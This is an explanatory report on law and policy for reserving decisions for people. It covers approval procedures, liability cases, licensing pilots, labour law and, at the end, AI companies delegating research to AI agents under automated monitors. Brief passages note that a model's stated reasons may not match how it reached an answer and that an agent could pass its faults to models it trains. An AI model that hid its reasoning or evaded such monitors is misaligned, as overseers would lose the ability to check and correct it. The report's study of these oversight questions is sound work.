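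A legislature could reserve less for people, by letting a supervised program treat mild cases or by giving the ban an expiry date. This makes sense if the decision is reserved because machines perform poorly. But if it is reserved because the state is locking someone up, better performance does not remove that reason, and an expiry date would mainly force lawmakers to reconsider their values.

Letting the person consult the machine is another way to reduce the drawbacks of reserving a decision for people. Solove and Matsumi call the idea that machines can improve human decisions the "Better Together Argument". The combination worked in the knee study, but it also brings back automation bias, and the person's signature can then hide the fact that the machine effectively made the choice. The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire but only a minute to question the system's classification.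 The time people had for each decision is harder to judge for a whole army. The Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, according to Antena 3, or one every 86 seconds. That figure does not show how many officers shared the work or how long before the war they had chosen the targets.

California's law deals with part of this problem by specifying what the clinician must consider. Even under that law, the insurer's software can approve the easy requests and send the rest to a doctor. She then knows that the software did not approve any of the requests she receives, which may influence her before she reads them. If some requests that the software would have approved were mixed in, she could infer less from a request being in her queue.

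Reserving decisions for people also requires enough people to make them. Medicare Advantage insurers handled nearly 50 million requests in 2023 and refused 3.2 million. If each review took a doctor 20 minutes and each doctor worked 1,800 hours a year, reviewing every request would take about 9,300 full-time doctors, while reviewing only the refusals would take about 600. If the insurers employed 60, they could spend only two minutes on each refusal.

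## Approval before a public body adopts a system

Institutional oversight means publicly justifying and approving a system before anyone adopts it, which is different from checking its individual outputs. An insurer may need hundreds of doctors to review its refusals one by one, but it chooses the software behind them only once every few years. A rule that applies when it chooses the software can focus on whether it should use the system at all. Most proposals for institutional oversight concern public bodies, because someone who depends on a benefits office can't take her claim elsewhere.

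### Green's two stages

Green doubts that reviewers can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes and wants governments to rely mainly on institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to publish a report justifying the choice and get the report approved by the public or a democratically accountable body.

Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition. For other uses, an agency would have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. Trustworthiness depends on tests of the algorithm's accuracy and fairness at the specific task, and on whether outsiders can inspect its code and training data.

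| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with an algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People alone decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mainly or wholly decides | People decide, with an algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Even an accurate algorithm can lead staff to make worse decisions, so the agency would also have to test how staff decide when using it. Green suggests starting with lay volunteers, who are quick to recruit, and then testing the staff who would use the system. Green found no policy in 2022 that required such a test before deployment. After adoption, the agency would continue to monitor the system's use, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for people of one race than another.

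### A welfare-fraud score

Suppose a benefits agency wants software to score 100,000 claims for fraud so that investigators know which to check. A trial suggests it would flag 5,000 claims, of which 1,200 would be fraudulent. If 2% of all claims are fraudulent, checking 5,000 at random would find about 100. The software would therefore find twelve times as many fraudulent claims, but it would also put 3,800 honest people under investigation.

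Under Green's table, the agency might justify using software to choose which files to check, which needs little discretion, but not to decide whether a claimant meant to deceive it, which needs a great deal. The agency would also have to explain what data the software was trained on. Records of past investigations cover only the people whom officials chose to investigate, so the software may rate a neighbourhood as risky because inspectors used to go there. Investigating a random sample of claims would help to reveal this bias.

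Next, the agency tests its investigators on old files from claimants known to be honest. Say they wrongly recommend stopping payments in 8% of cases when they can't see the score, and in 14% when they see a high one. Across 3,800 honest people, showing the score would raise wrong recommendations from 304 to 532. The agency could fix this flaw before anyone loses a payment by letting the software pick the files but hiding the scores from investigators.

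Publishing the report lets outsiders find flaws that the agency missed. A group representing seasonal workers might notice that the score treats uneven earnings as suspicious, much as Robodebt did.

The last step is approval. For city departments, Green points to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires them to get the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology. The department publishes a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal. For state and federal agencies, he suggests something like notice and comment, the procedure US agencies use to make regulations. The agency publishes a proposal, accepts comments and explains how its final version takes them into account. This is a weaker check than the council's veto, because the agency makes the final decision and opponents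 who still object have to go to court.

### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes a stricter procedure for the most dangerous uses. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, published the proposal online. O'Keefe argues that legislators can't foresee all the choices that make a government system safe or dangerous, such as how to test it and who may give it instructions, but thinks it would be unwise to leave those choices to the executive's good faith.

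His solution resembles the US Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. Using AI for these would be illegal by default. To use a particular system, the president would send Congress a proposal with test results, safeguards, a list of permitted users and purposes, and the changes the government could make later. Congress could negotiate, add conditions or an expiry date, and approve that one system by passing an ordinary law. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

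O'Keefe imagines a system that combines mortgage applications, camera footage and intelligence reports to find crimes. It might catch many criminals, but a government could also use it to investigate its opponents while sparing its friends. Today that would take many investigators and prosecutors, some of whom might refuse or report it. An AI system could do the work of a whole department, and the risk of prosecution or a damaged reputation would not deter it. O'Keefe concludes that the design of such a system could matter at least as much as the choice of a department head, whom the Senate must already confirm.

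Members of Congress would find it easier to judge one documented system than to write rules for every system that might exist, but they might still judge it badly. O'Keefe accepts that Congress is gridlocked and short of technical knowledge, and he wants it to set up its own office of AI experts, with separate staff for each party. Under a default ban, gridlock would block useful systems along with dangerous ones. But a president whose party controlled Congress might win approval with little scrutiny.

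The proposal would also leave out most systems that make decisions about people's benefits. O'Keefe would exempt many agencies entirely and approve some "narrow" AI in advance, because such AI is unlikely to replace so many civil servants that they could no longer check the executive. The welfare-fraud score would probably qualify as narrow, but it could still harm thousands of claimants, so it would need something like Green's procedure.

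### Overseeing a better-informed agent

A council or legislature that approves a system has to judge something its supplier understands better. Legislatures have long had this problem with the expert agencies they create. An environmental agency knows more about chemicals than Congress does, and it may drift from its purpose, for example by growing too close to the industry it regulates. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in administrative law, the law that governs such agencies. He asks specifically when people should let AI systems help govern AI, for instance by proposing the thresholds that trigger a full safety evaluation.

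Caputo draws five lessons. Lawmakers can adjust how much freedom an expert agent has. The US Supreme Court did this in 2024 when it stopped deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes. Lawmakers should delegate for limited purposes, with clear guidance, and may keep some decisions. When they can't judge an answer, they can still check how the agent reached it. A court that knows little chemistry can ask whether an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Public comments bring in local knowledge and make the result more legitimate. Relying on someone with more expertise is sometimes right, because Congress could not do every agency's work and remain a representative legislature.

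Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but this requirement is weak in practice. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking such a principle in only two cases, both in 1935. An instruction to "reduce fraud" might well pass the test, but it would not settle how many honest people the agency may investigate for each fraudster it finds.

The lesson about reasons holds only if the reasons given are true. A court can compare an agency's explanation with the memos its officials wrote at the time, but a language model's account of its reasoning may not describe how it produced the answer. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* warns that the executive becomes harder to hold to account when its systems don't readily reveal how they reached a result. It adds that AI may weaken leaks and disagreements between agencies, which are among the checks on national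 security work. Caputo is more hopeful, and thinks research into models' internal workings could eventually show people more about why an AI system acted than they can learn about why an agency did. Until it does, a requirement to give reasons will restrain an agency more than a model.

Software is in one respect easier to oversee than an agency. A council can ask a supplier to test a system on 10,000 invented cases before adopting it, which nobody can do with a new agency. However, the results may not hold for long. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She ran the same setup five times, and about 5% of the questions received a different topic at least once. A supplier's update could change far more, so an approval has to specify which changes would require a new approval.

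### What governments already require

Canada has one of the most developed approval processes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, requires a federal department to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses an automated decision system. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. The table gives the main requirements in the 2023 version of the directive.

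| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | None | May be the machine's | None |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | One expert | May be the machine's | None |
| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | One expert | A person's | The department's deputy head |
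| IV | Very high; permanent | Two experts | A person's | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The government amended the directive in June 2025 and gave existing systems until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the directive may also cover AI agents, because it applies to systems that assist human judgement as well as those that replace it.

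That broad scope is the directive's main advantage over laws such as Article 22 of the GDPR. A department couldn't avoid the directive by having an investigator sign off on each fraud score. Its weakness is that departments fill in the questionnaire themselves. A score of 50% puts a system at Level II, where a machine may make the decision and nobody has to approve the system, while a slightly higher score puts it at Level III. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that departments can't lower the level just by adopting the required safeguards. But they can still give optimistic answers about how easily a claimant would recover from losing her benefits.

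Once the EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk uses apply, Article 27 will require public bodies to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using most high-risk systems. The assessment must describe how the body will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what the body will do if something goes wrong. The body must notify a regulator of the results but doesn't have to wait for its approval.

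American federal agencies received similar instructions in April 2025, when the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies had a year to start testing these systems before use, assessing their impact, and having the assessment reviewed by someone who did not build the system. They must stop using systems that don't comply, but an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, as long as the agency publishes a summary of the waiver.

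Green considers it essential to have evidence from tests that reviewers can catch the system's mistakes, but none of these rules specifically requires it. Canada requires training, Article 27 requires a description of the oversight, and the American memorandum requires both training and realistic testing of the system. The rules also leave the decision to adopt a system with the executive. Ministerial approval at Level IV in Canada comes closest to democratic approval, but the ministers belong to the government that wants the system.

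### Compliance, and whether assessments stop anything

Departments have been slow to publish Canadian assessments. They had released only 18 by 2024, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. In November 2025 the government launched a public register of its AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, counted 409 systems in it, from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. Comparing 18 with 409 would exaggerate the failure to publish, because the figures come from different years and many registered systems don't make or support decisions about anyone. Das and colleagues found that 86% are for internal use and only about a fifth use personal information.

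They also found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or when they may depart from it. A claimant could find out that a system exists without learning enough to challenge it. Australian agencies must publish statements about their use of AI, but Johnson (2026) reports research showing that many failed to do so properly.

It is harder to find out whether assessments have stopped any systems. A Canadian department that drops a proposal before finishing the questionnaire has nothing to publish, so the public record consists mostly of systems that went ahead. A low number of known rejections could mean that assessments are ineffective or that departments abandon bad proposals early.

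Review has stopped a system before use in at least one documented case. West Midlands Police in England consults an ethics committee with outside members about its data projects. In 2020 a team developing software to predict serious violence discovered a coding error that had made the software look much more accurate than it was. The committee unanimously refused to support further work on it in that form, and police never used it in operations. The committee's role was to give the developers someone to report the error to who had no stake in the project.

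An assessment can also matter later, because a court can examine it. South Wales Police assessed how its live facial recognition would affect privacy, and used the system on about 50 occasions between 2017 and 2019. In 2020, three years after the first use, the Court of Appeal ruled that this use was unlawful, partly because the assessment was inadequate and the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. Green wants an approving body to do this kind of review before a system is adopted. The force suspended the system and brought it back after further testing.

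### Who gets a say

Councils such as Cambridge's can refuse a system, but they answer to a majority that may never deal with it. Voters who don't claim benefits may be happy with a fraud score that causes 3,800 claimants to be wrongly investigated. Public approval therefore does not replace rights that people can enforce in court, or bans like those Green puts first.

Citizens' juries offer a more considered view than a public meeting. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator and its partners assembled two, in Coventry and Manchester, whose members heard from experts over several days before voting. Jurors generally valued accuracy above an explanation for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. Their views informed the regulator's guidance, though they had no particular system to approve or reject. An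 agency could put its fraud score to a similar jury that includes some benefit claimants.

### Delay, paperwork and private companies

Approval takes time, and *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US government is already falling behind private companies in using AI. If the fraud score would save £200,000 a month, a six-month approval process costs £1.2 million. If a faulty score would lead to £20 million in refunds and legal bills, a review with more than a 6% chance of preventing that is worth the delay. For software that sorts incoming post, the possible loss might be too small to justify any review. Green and O'Keefe both limit approval to high-stakes uses, and O'Keefe would let agencies develop and test systems without approval.

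There is more evidence for the worry that assessments become paperwork. Yorke studied 37 British and EU documents on checking AI in public services. They generally expect testing and human oversight, but leave organisations to make important choices about what to measure and what result is good enough. Her experiment shows how much those choices matter. Measured accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0% when she kept only the questions on which eight versions of the setup agreed, although no answer had changed. The same rule for sending doubtful answers to a person flagged 0.9% of answers in one version and 41% in another. An agency could therefore promise human review of doubtful cases and review almost none. A council could prevent some of this by requiring the agency to choose its tests and pass marks before testing begins, and to state the error rate at which it would withdraw the system.

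Private companies rarely need anyone's approval to adopt decision-making software, though some must assess it. Article 27 also covers private providers of public services, lenders that score borrowers, and insurers that price life and health cover. The GDPR requires any organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk, and to consult the regulator if it can't reduce that risk enough. Dana's employer would probably have had to assess its warehouse software, but not to show her the result. In the United States, Colorado's 2024 AI Act called for impact assessments of high-risk systems. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the state postponed the Act until at least June 2026, and the law it passed in May 2026 offers people a review after the decision.

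The case for public approval of a company's software is stronger when the company makes decisions on the government's behalf than when it runs a warehouse. Taxpayers fund Medicare Advantage, and the government could refuse to contract with an insurer until the insurer had justified using a tool such as nH Predict. The government could ask for the evidence that Green wants from agencies, including a test of whether the insurer's doctors overrule the tool when a patient's notes contradict it.

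## Liability, licensing, labour and safety law

Air Canada did not need approval to let a chatbot answer customers' questions, but it had to pay when the chatbot misled one of them, under a rule about careless statements that is much older than chatbots. Many other laws that do not mention AI also affect where the boundary between human and machine decisions falls, by changing who pays for a mistake, who may act, whom an employer must consult and what a company must prove first.

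### Who pays for a mistake

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had used the chatbot in November 2022 while booking flights after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page on the same website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused a refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

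The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools. The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada weakened its case by failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. The award was also small. If only one misled passenger in fifty went to the tribunal, the airline would pay an average of about C$16 per wrong answer, although each wrong answer cost a passenger about C$650.

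A company's choice between human review and full automation depends partly on that gap. Suppose its software gets 2% of cases wrong, and each error costs the person affected £1,000. Review costs £5 a case and catches 70% of the errors. The average harm is £20 a case without review and £6 with it, so spending £5 prevents £14 of harm. The table shows what each option costs the company, ignoring any correct results that reviewers wrongly change.

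| Share of the harm the company pays for | Cost per case without review | Cost per case with review | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £0 | £5.00 | Automating |
| 20% | £4.00 | £6.20 | Automating |
| 50% | £10.00 | £8.00 | Reviewing |
| 100% | £20.00 | £11.00 | Reviewing |

Review saves the company money when its cost per case is less than *s* × *e* × *c* × *L*, where *s* is the share of the harm the company pays for, *e* is the error rate, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch and *L* is the loss from each error. With these figures, review is worth paying for only if the company bears at least 36% of the harm.

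Even a fully liable company would do better without human review if the supplier cut the error rate to 0.5%, because review would then prevent only £3.50 of harm a case. This result should appeal to people who care mainly about the quality of decisions. Susienka would object that courts rarely award damages for having a machine decide.

### Paying for a signature

A company can also pay someone to sign without really checking. Suppose this costs 50p a case and catches 5% of the errors, which leaves £19 of harm. A fully liable company would pay £19.50 a case, compared with £11 for a real review. But if a human signature defeated three-quarters of the claims whether or not the signer had really checked, the company would pay £5.25 for the nominal review and £6.50 for the real one. It would save £1.25 a case by choosing the nominal review, while the people affected would suffer £13 more harm.

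A reviewer's signature is a weaker defence for a company when the reviewer is its own employee than when the reviewer is an independent professional or works for another company, because employers generally have to pay for their staff's careless mistakes at work.

Criminal law can also place the blame on an individual. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators concluded that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber, which had previously cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, for failing to guard against the complacency of people monitoring an automated system. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral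 crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

### When the supplier and the employer are different companies

Derek Mobley says that employers using software from Workday, an American human-resources company, rejected him for more than 100 jobs, several of them within hours. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. She wrote that an artificial distinction between software and human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

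Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages one group even if nobody intended it to. Workday says that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. As in the nH Predict case, the company points to people's formal authority to decide, while the plaintiffs say the software had that authority in practice.

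More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse to certify a wider class that could include millions of applicants, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Workday argues that each customer sets up the software differently and that most have never used the feature that compares a CV with the skills in a job advertisement. Lin plans to hear arguments on the wider class in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

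If Workday wins on this point, the 15,000 could still sue individually. But a lawsuit about an algorithm needs expensive experts, and few rejected applicants could afford them. In the calculation above, breaking up the group would reduce the share of any harm that Workday has to pay for, even if the software treated every applicant unlawfully.

### Who may act

Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains that most American states let only licensed practitioners issue prescriptions, and that their laws assume those practitioners are human. Software may draft a prescription, but a licensed person has to authorise it. These laws reserve a decision for people without mentioning AI. They also give practitioners a reason to check the draft, since they can lose their licences for carelessness.

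Utah has begun to make exceptions to state rules. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the relevant regulator can agree not to enforce particular rules against a named company for up to a year, and can extend the agreement up to twice, by one year each time. The first medical agreement covers Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The software may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs.

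In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the software sends the renewal directly and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards, when the patient may already have the pills. In the third, doctors check only a random sample.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It wrote that each refill requires clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects or no longer need the drug, and it asked the state to suspend the programme. The state refused. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce noted that the board is advisory and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. Board members have a financial interest in keeping this work for clinicians, but their medical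 point could still be right.

During the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctors therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6.5% of all cases. The sample was small, and the state has begun an independent review.

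The state has since tightened the agreement. Doctronic originally had to complete 250 prescriptions in total before it could apply for the second phase. It now needs 250 within each group of drugs, and only that group advances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an app from Nolla Health write first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then checks at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The app costs about $5 a month and a custom-mixed medicine about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit.

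*Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports that, to advance, Nolla's app must agree with its reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a patient who needs immediate referral to a doctor. The strictness of the second condition depends on how many such patients the app sees. If there were 20 among the first 100, an app that misses one in ten of them on average would still have a 12% chance of missing none. That risk is tolerable for acne cream, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but the same test would be too weak for a heart drug.

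Every AI-generated prescription in these pilots carries a licensed doctor's name. Once doctors check only a tenth of Nolla's prescriptions, the rest may carry the name of a doctor who has never read them. The state reduces the danger of a moral crumple zone, in which the doctor takes the blame for the AI's errors, by requiring companies to insure themselves against those errors. Patients keep the right to sue.

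Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

In May 2025 the regulator for solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose AI helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small-claims court. The regulator let the AI do much of a lawyer's work but still required the firm to be licensed. The client must approve each step, the system may not propose case law, and named solicitors answer for the work.

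### Evidence before each step

The FDA clears most medical devices that need its review by finding them substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. A new kind of device needs more evidence. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eyes of adults with diabetes and was the first device to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. In a trial of 900 patients at ten clinics, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild eye disease and 89.5% of those without it. The authorisation moved the boundary between human and machine decisions only for this disease in adults with diabetes.

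Software can change after authorisation, so since 2022 US law has let manufacturers ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes each change, how the company will test it and what risks it creates. For example, an approved plan might let a manufacturer retrain its software on pictures from a new camera without a new application, as long as accuracy stays above a set level.

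Congress has also exempted some software that advises clinicians from device regulation, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Suppliers therefore have a reason to keep a clinician between the software and the patient, even if the clinician rarely does that review.

Aviation regulators have reduced crews gradually. Many airliners once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly a new generation of jets, and airlines phased out the flight engineer's position. American and European rules still require two pilots on large passenger jets.

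Manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that, with today's cockpits, this would be as safe as current operations. The pilot at the controls might fall asleep or become ill, with no colleague there to notice or to catch a mistake. EASA turned to studying smarter cockpits instead of preparing rules for smaller crews. The proposal's supporters had to prove that it was safe, even though the study had not shown it to be dangerous. A trial of 900 flights cannot provide that proof, because serious accidents are too rare.

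In stock trading, where machines act too quickly for a person to approve each order, regulators rely on limits set in advance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above a credit limit or with an obviously wrong price or size. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

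In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the problem before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. In 2013 Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under its market access rule. Better automatic limits would have protected the firm more reliably than assigning another employee to read the emails.

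Regulators also added controls as they learned about new failures. After stock prices briefly collapsed in May 2010, they introduced automatic trading pauses for individual stocks, and later replaced these with limits on how far a price could move.

### Who must be consulted

German employers need the agreement of the works council, which employees elect to represent them, before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. If Dana's warehouse had been in Germany and had a council, her employer would have needed this agreement for its scoring software. The council could have insisted that waiting for a scanner not count as idle time. Since 2021 councils have also had the right to bring in an expert, at the employer's expense, when they need to assess AI.

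Only a minority of German workplaces have a works council, and the council's veto covers monitoring rather than AI in general. In 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer could not see what they did in those accounts.

The EU's Platform Work Directive is newer and deals with algorithms directly. Member states must write it into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers people who find work through platforms such as Uber, whether they are employees or self-employed. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close their accounts. Platforms must give written reasons for such decisions and answer a request for review within two weeks.

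The directive also protects the people who oversee the system from being dismissed or disciplined for overriding it. NaviHealth's case managers could have benefited from that protection. But the directive does not cover ordinary employers, so it would not help Dana.

Unions can negotiate limits that no legislature has passed. The Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. In the resulting agreement, the studios accepted that AI output would not count as literary material, so they could not use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The studios also could not require writers to use AI, and had to disclose when material they gave writers was AI-generated. Writers could still use AI if the studio consented.

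The agreement ran until May 2026, when both sides could reconsider its terms. Those terms depended on the studios needing writers enough to make concessions, and Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to erode that kind of bargaining power.

### Whether existing law is enough

In 2023 four US agencies said that their existing powers covered automated systems. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". *Moffatt* supports that view, since the tribunal held the airline responsible without needing a new rule. General rules also go out of date more slowly than a law that refers to a particular technique or the cost of training a model. Liability also leaves companies free to reduce errors with better software, better reviewers or both.

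People have to know about a decision before they can challenge it. Experts suggest that there have been few lawsuits over AI hiring tools because many applicants don't know that employers use them, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report. Even a lawsuit may not reveal whether an employer used AI. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent cases that show an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without a court ever deciding that question.

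The law can also have gaps. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the US age-discrimination law, according to HR Dive. Lin has allowed such claims against Workday, but a higher court could overrule her. Enforcement also depends on the government. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered two of the agencies behind the 2023 declaration, the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement.

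Lawsuits are slow compared with the spread of software. Workday processed almost a million job applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review. At that rate, it would handle more than a billion applications between the filing of Mobley's lawsuit and the hearing in March 2027, although not every customer uses the AI tools. Some harms also leave nobody with a good legal claim. If a hospital's doctors gradually lose the skill to work without software, individual patients may be unable to prove that this caused their injuries.

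Legislators evidently think more laws are needed. Curl and Rozenshtein report that American states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. These bills cover subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI, so the totals are a poor measure of legislation on human and machine decisions.

Existing law works best when a mistake costs someone money and that person can see who made it. Where people cannot see the mistake, a modest new duty to tell them about the system and keep records of its use would make the older laws much more effective. That duty would not preserve skills or keep a human fallback, because doing so requires rules that apply before anyone can prove harm.

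| Tool | What it controls | When it applies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Who pays for mistakes | Mostly after the harm | Errors that nobody notices or can afford to pursue |
| Discrimination law | Unjustified disadvantages for protected groups | Mostly after a complaint | Applicants who do not know that software assessed them |
| Professional licensing | Who may authorise certain acts | Before and during practice | Unlicensed work, and signatures without real review |
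| Medical-device approval | Evidence for a product and its planned changes | Before sale and before major changes | Exempt software, and how clinicians use the device |
| Two-pilot rule | The minimum crew | On every flight | Whether both pilots are alert |
| Market-access rule | The size, price and credit risk of orders | Before each order reaches the market | Harmful trades within the limits |
| Works councils | Technology that can monitor workers | Before introduction | Workplaces without a council, and people outside the workforce |
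| Platform Work Directive | Account restrictions and other automated management | Before and after decisions | Workers outside digital platforms |
| Collective agreements | Whatever the two sides negotiate | While the agreement lasts | Workers with little bargaining power |

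## How AI companies are delegating their own research decisions

Frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced AI models, now use those models to help develop the next ones. An AI agent that helps to train or test a new model could pass its faults on to that model and so affect everyone who uses it. The boundary between human and machine decisions is easier to track here than in most industries, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI does. But the companies choose what to measure and mostly do the measuring themselves.

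Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, divide AI research into execution, review and decision-making. They split decision-making into direction-setting (choosing the questions and experiments) and authorisation (approving steps that would do serious or lasting harm if they were wrong).

| Function | Public evidence from 2026 | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
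| Execution | Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, as of November | Mostly agents, under human direction |
| Review | People at Anthropic read about 50 flagged records of agents' work a week | Mostly automated monitors |
| Direction-setting | Agents designed every experiment in one Anthropic project | People set priorities, and agents choose some experiments |
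| Authorisation | Company policies leave decisions such as releasing a model to senior staff | People |

### How Anthropic measures delegation

Anthropic rates AI's role in its research on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At level 0 AI plays no part, and at level 5 it works without people. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

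Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to assess AI-generated work is risky. The categories can also exaggerate change. If many tasks were already close to the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement could move them all across it within months.

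Anthropic suggests in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that other companies could produce the same index from their own records and have a third party check it. OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at each kind of task, but not how independently they work.

The share of code that AI writes is easier to count than the decisions AI makes, but it doesn't show who decided what the code should do. OpenAI's research organisation reports 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, a figure that does not separate useful work from dead ends.

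### How much people review

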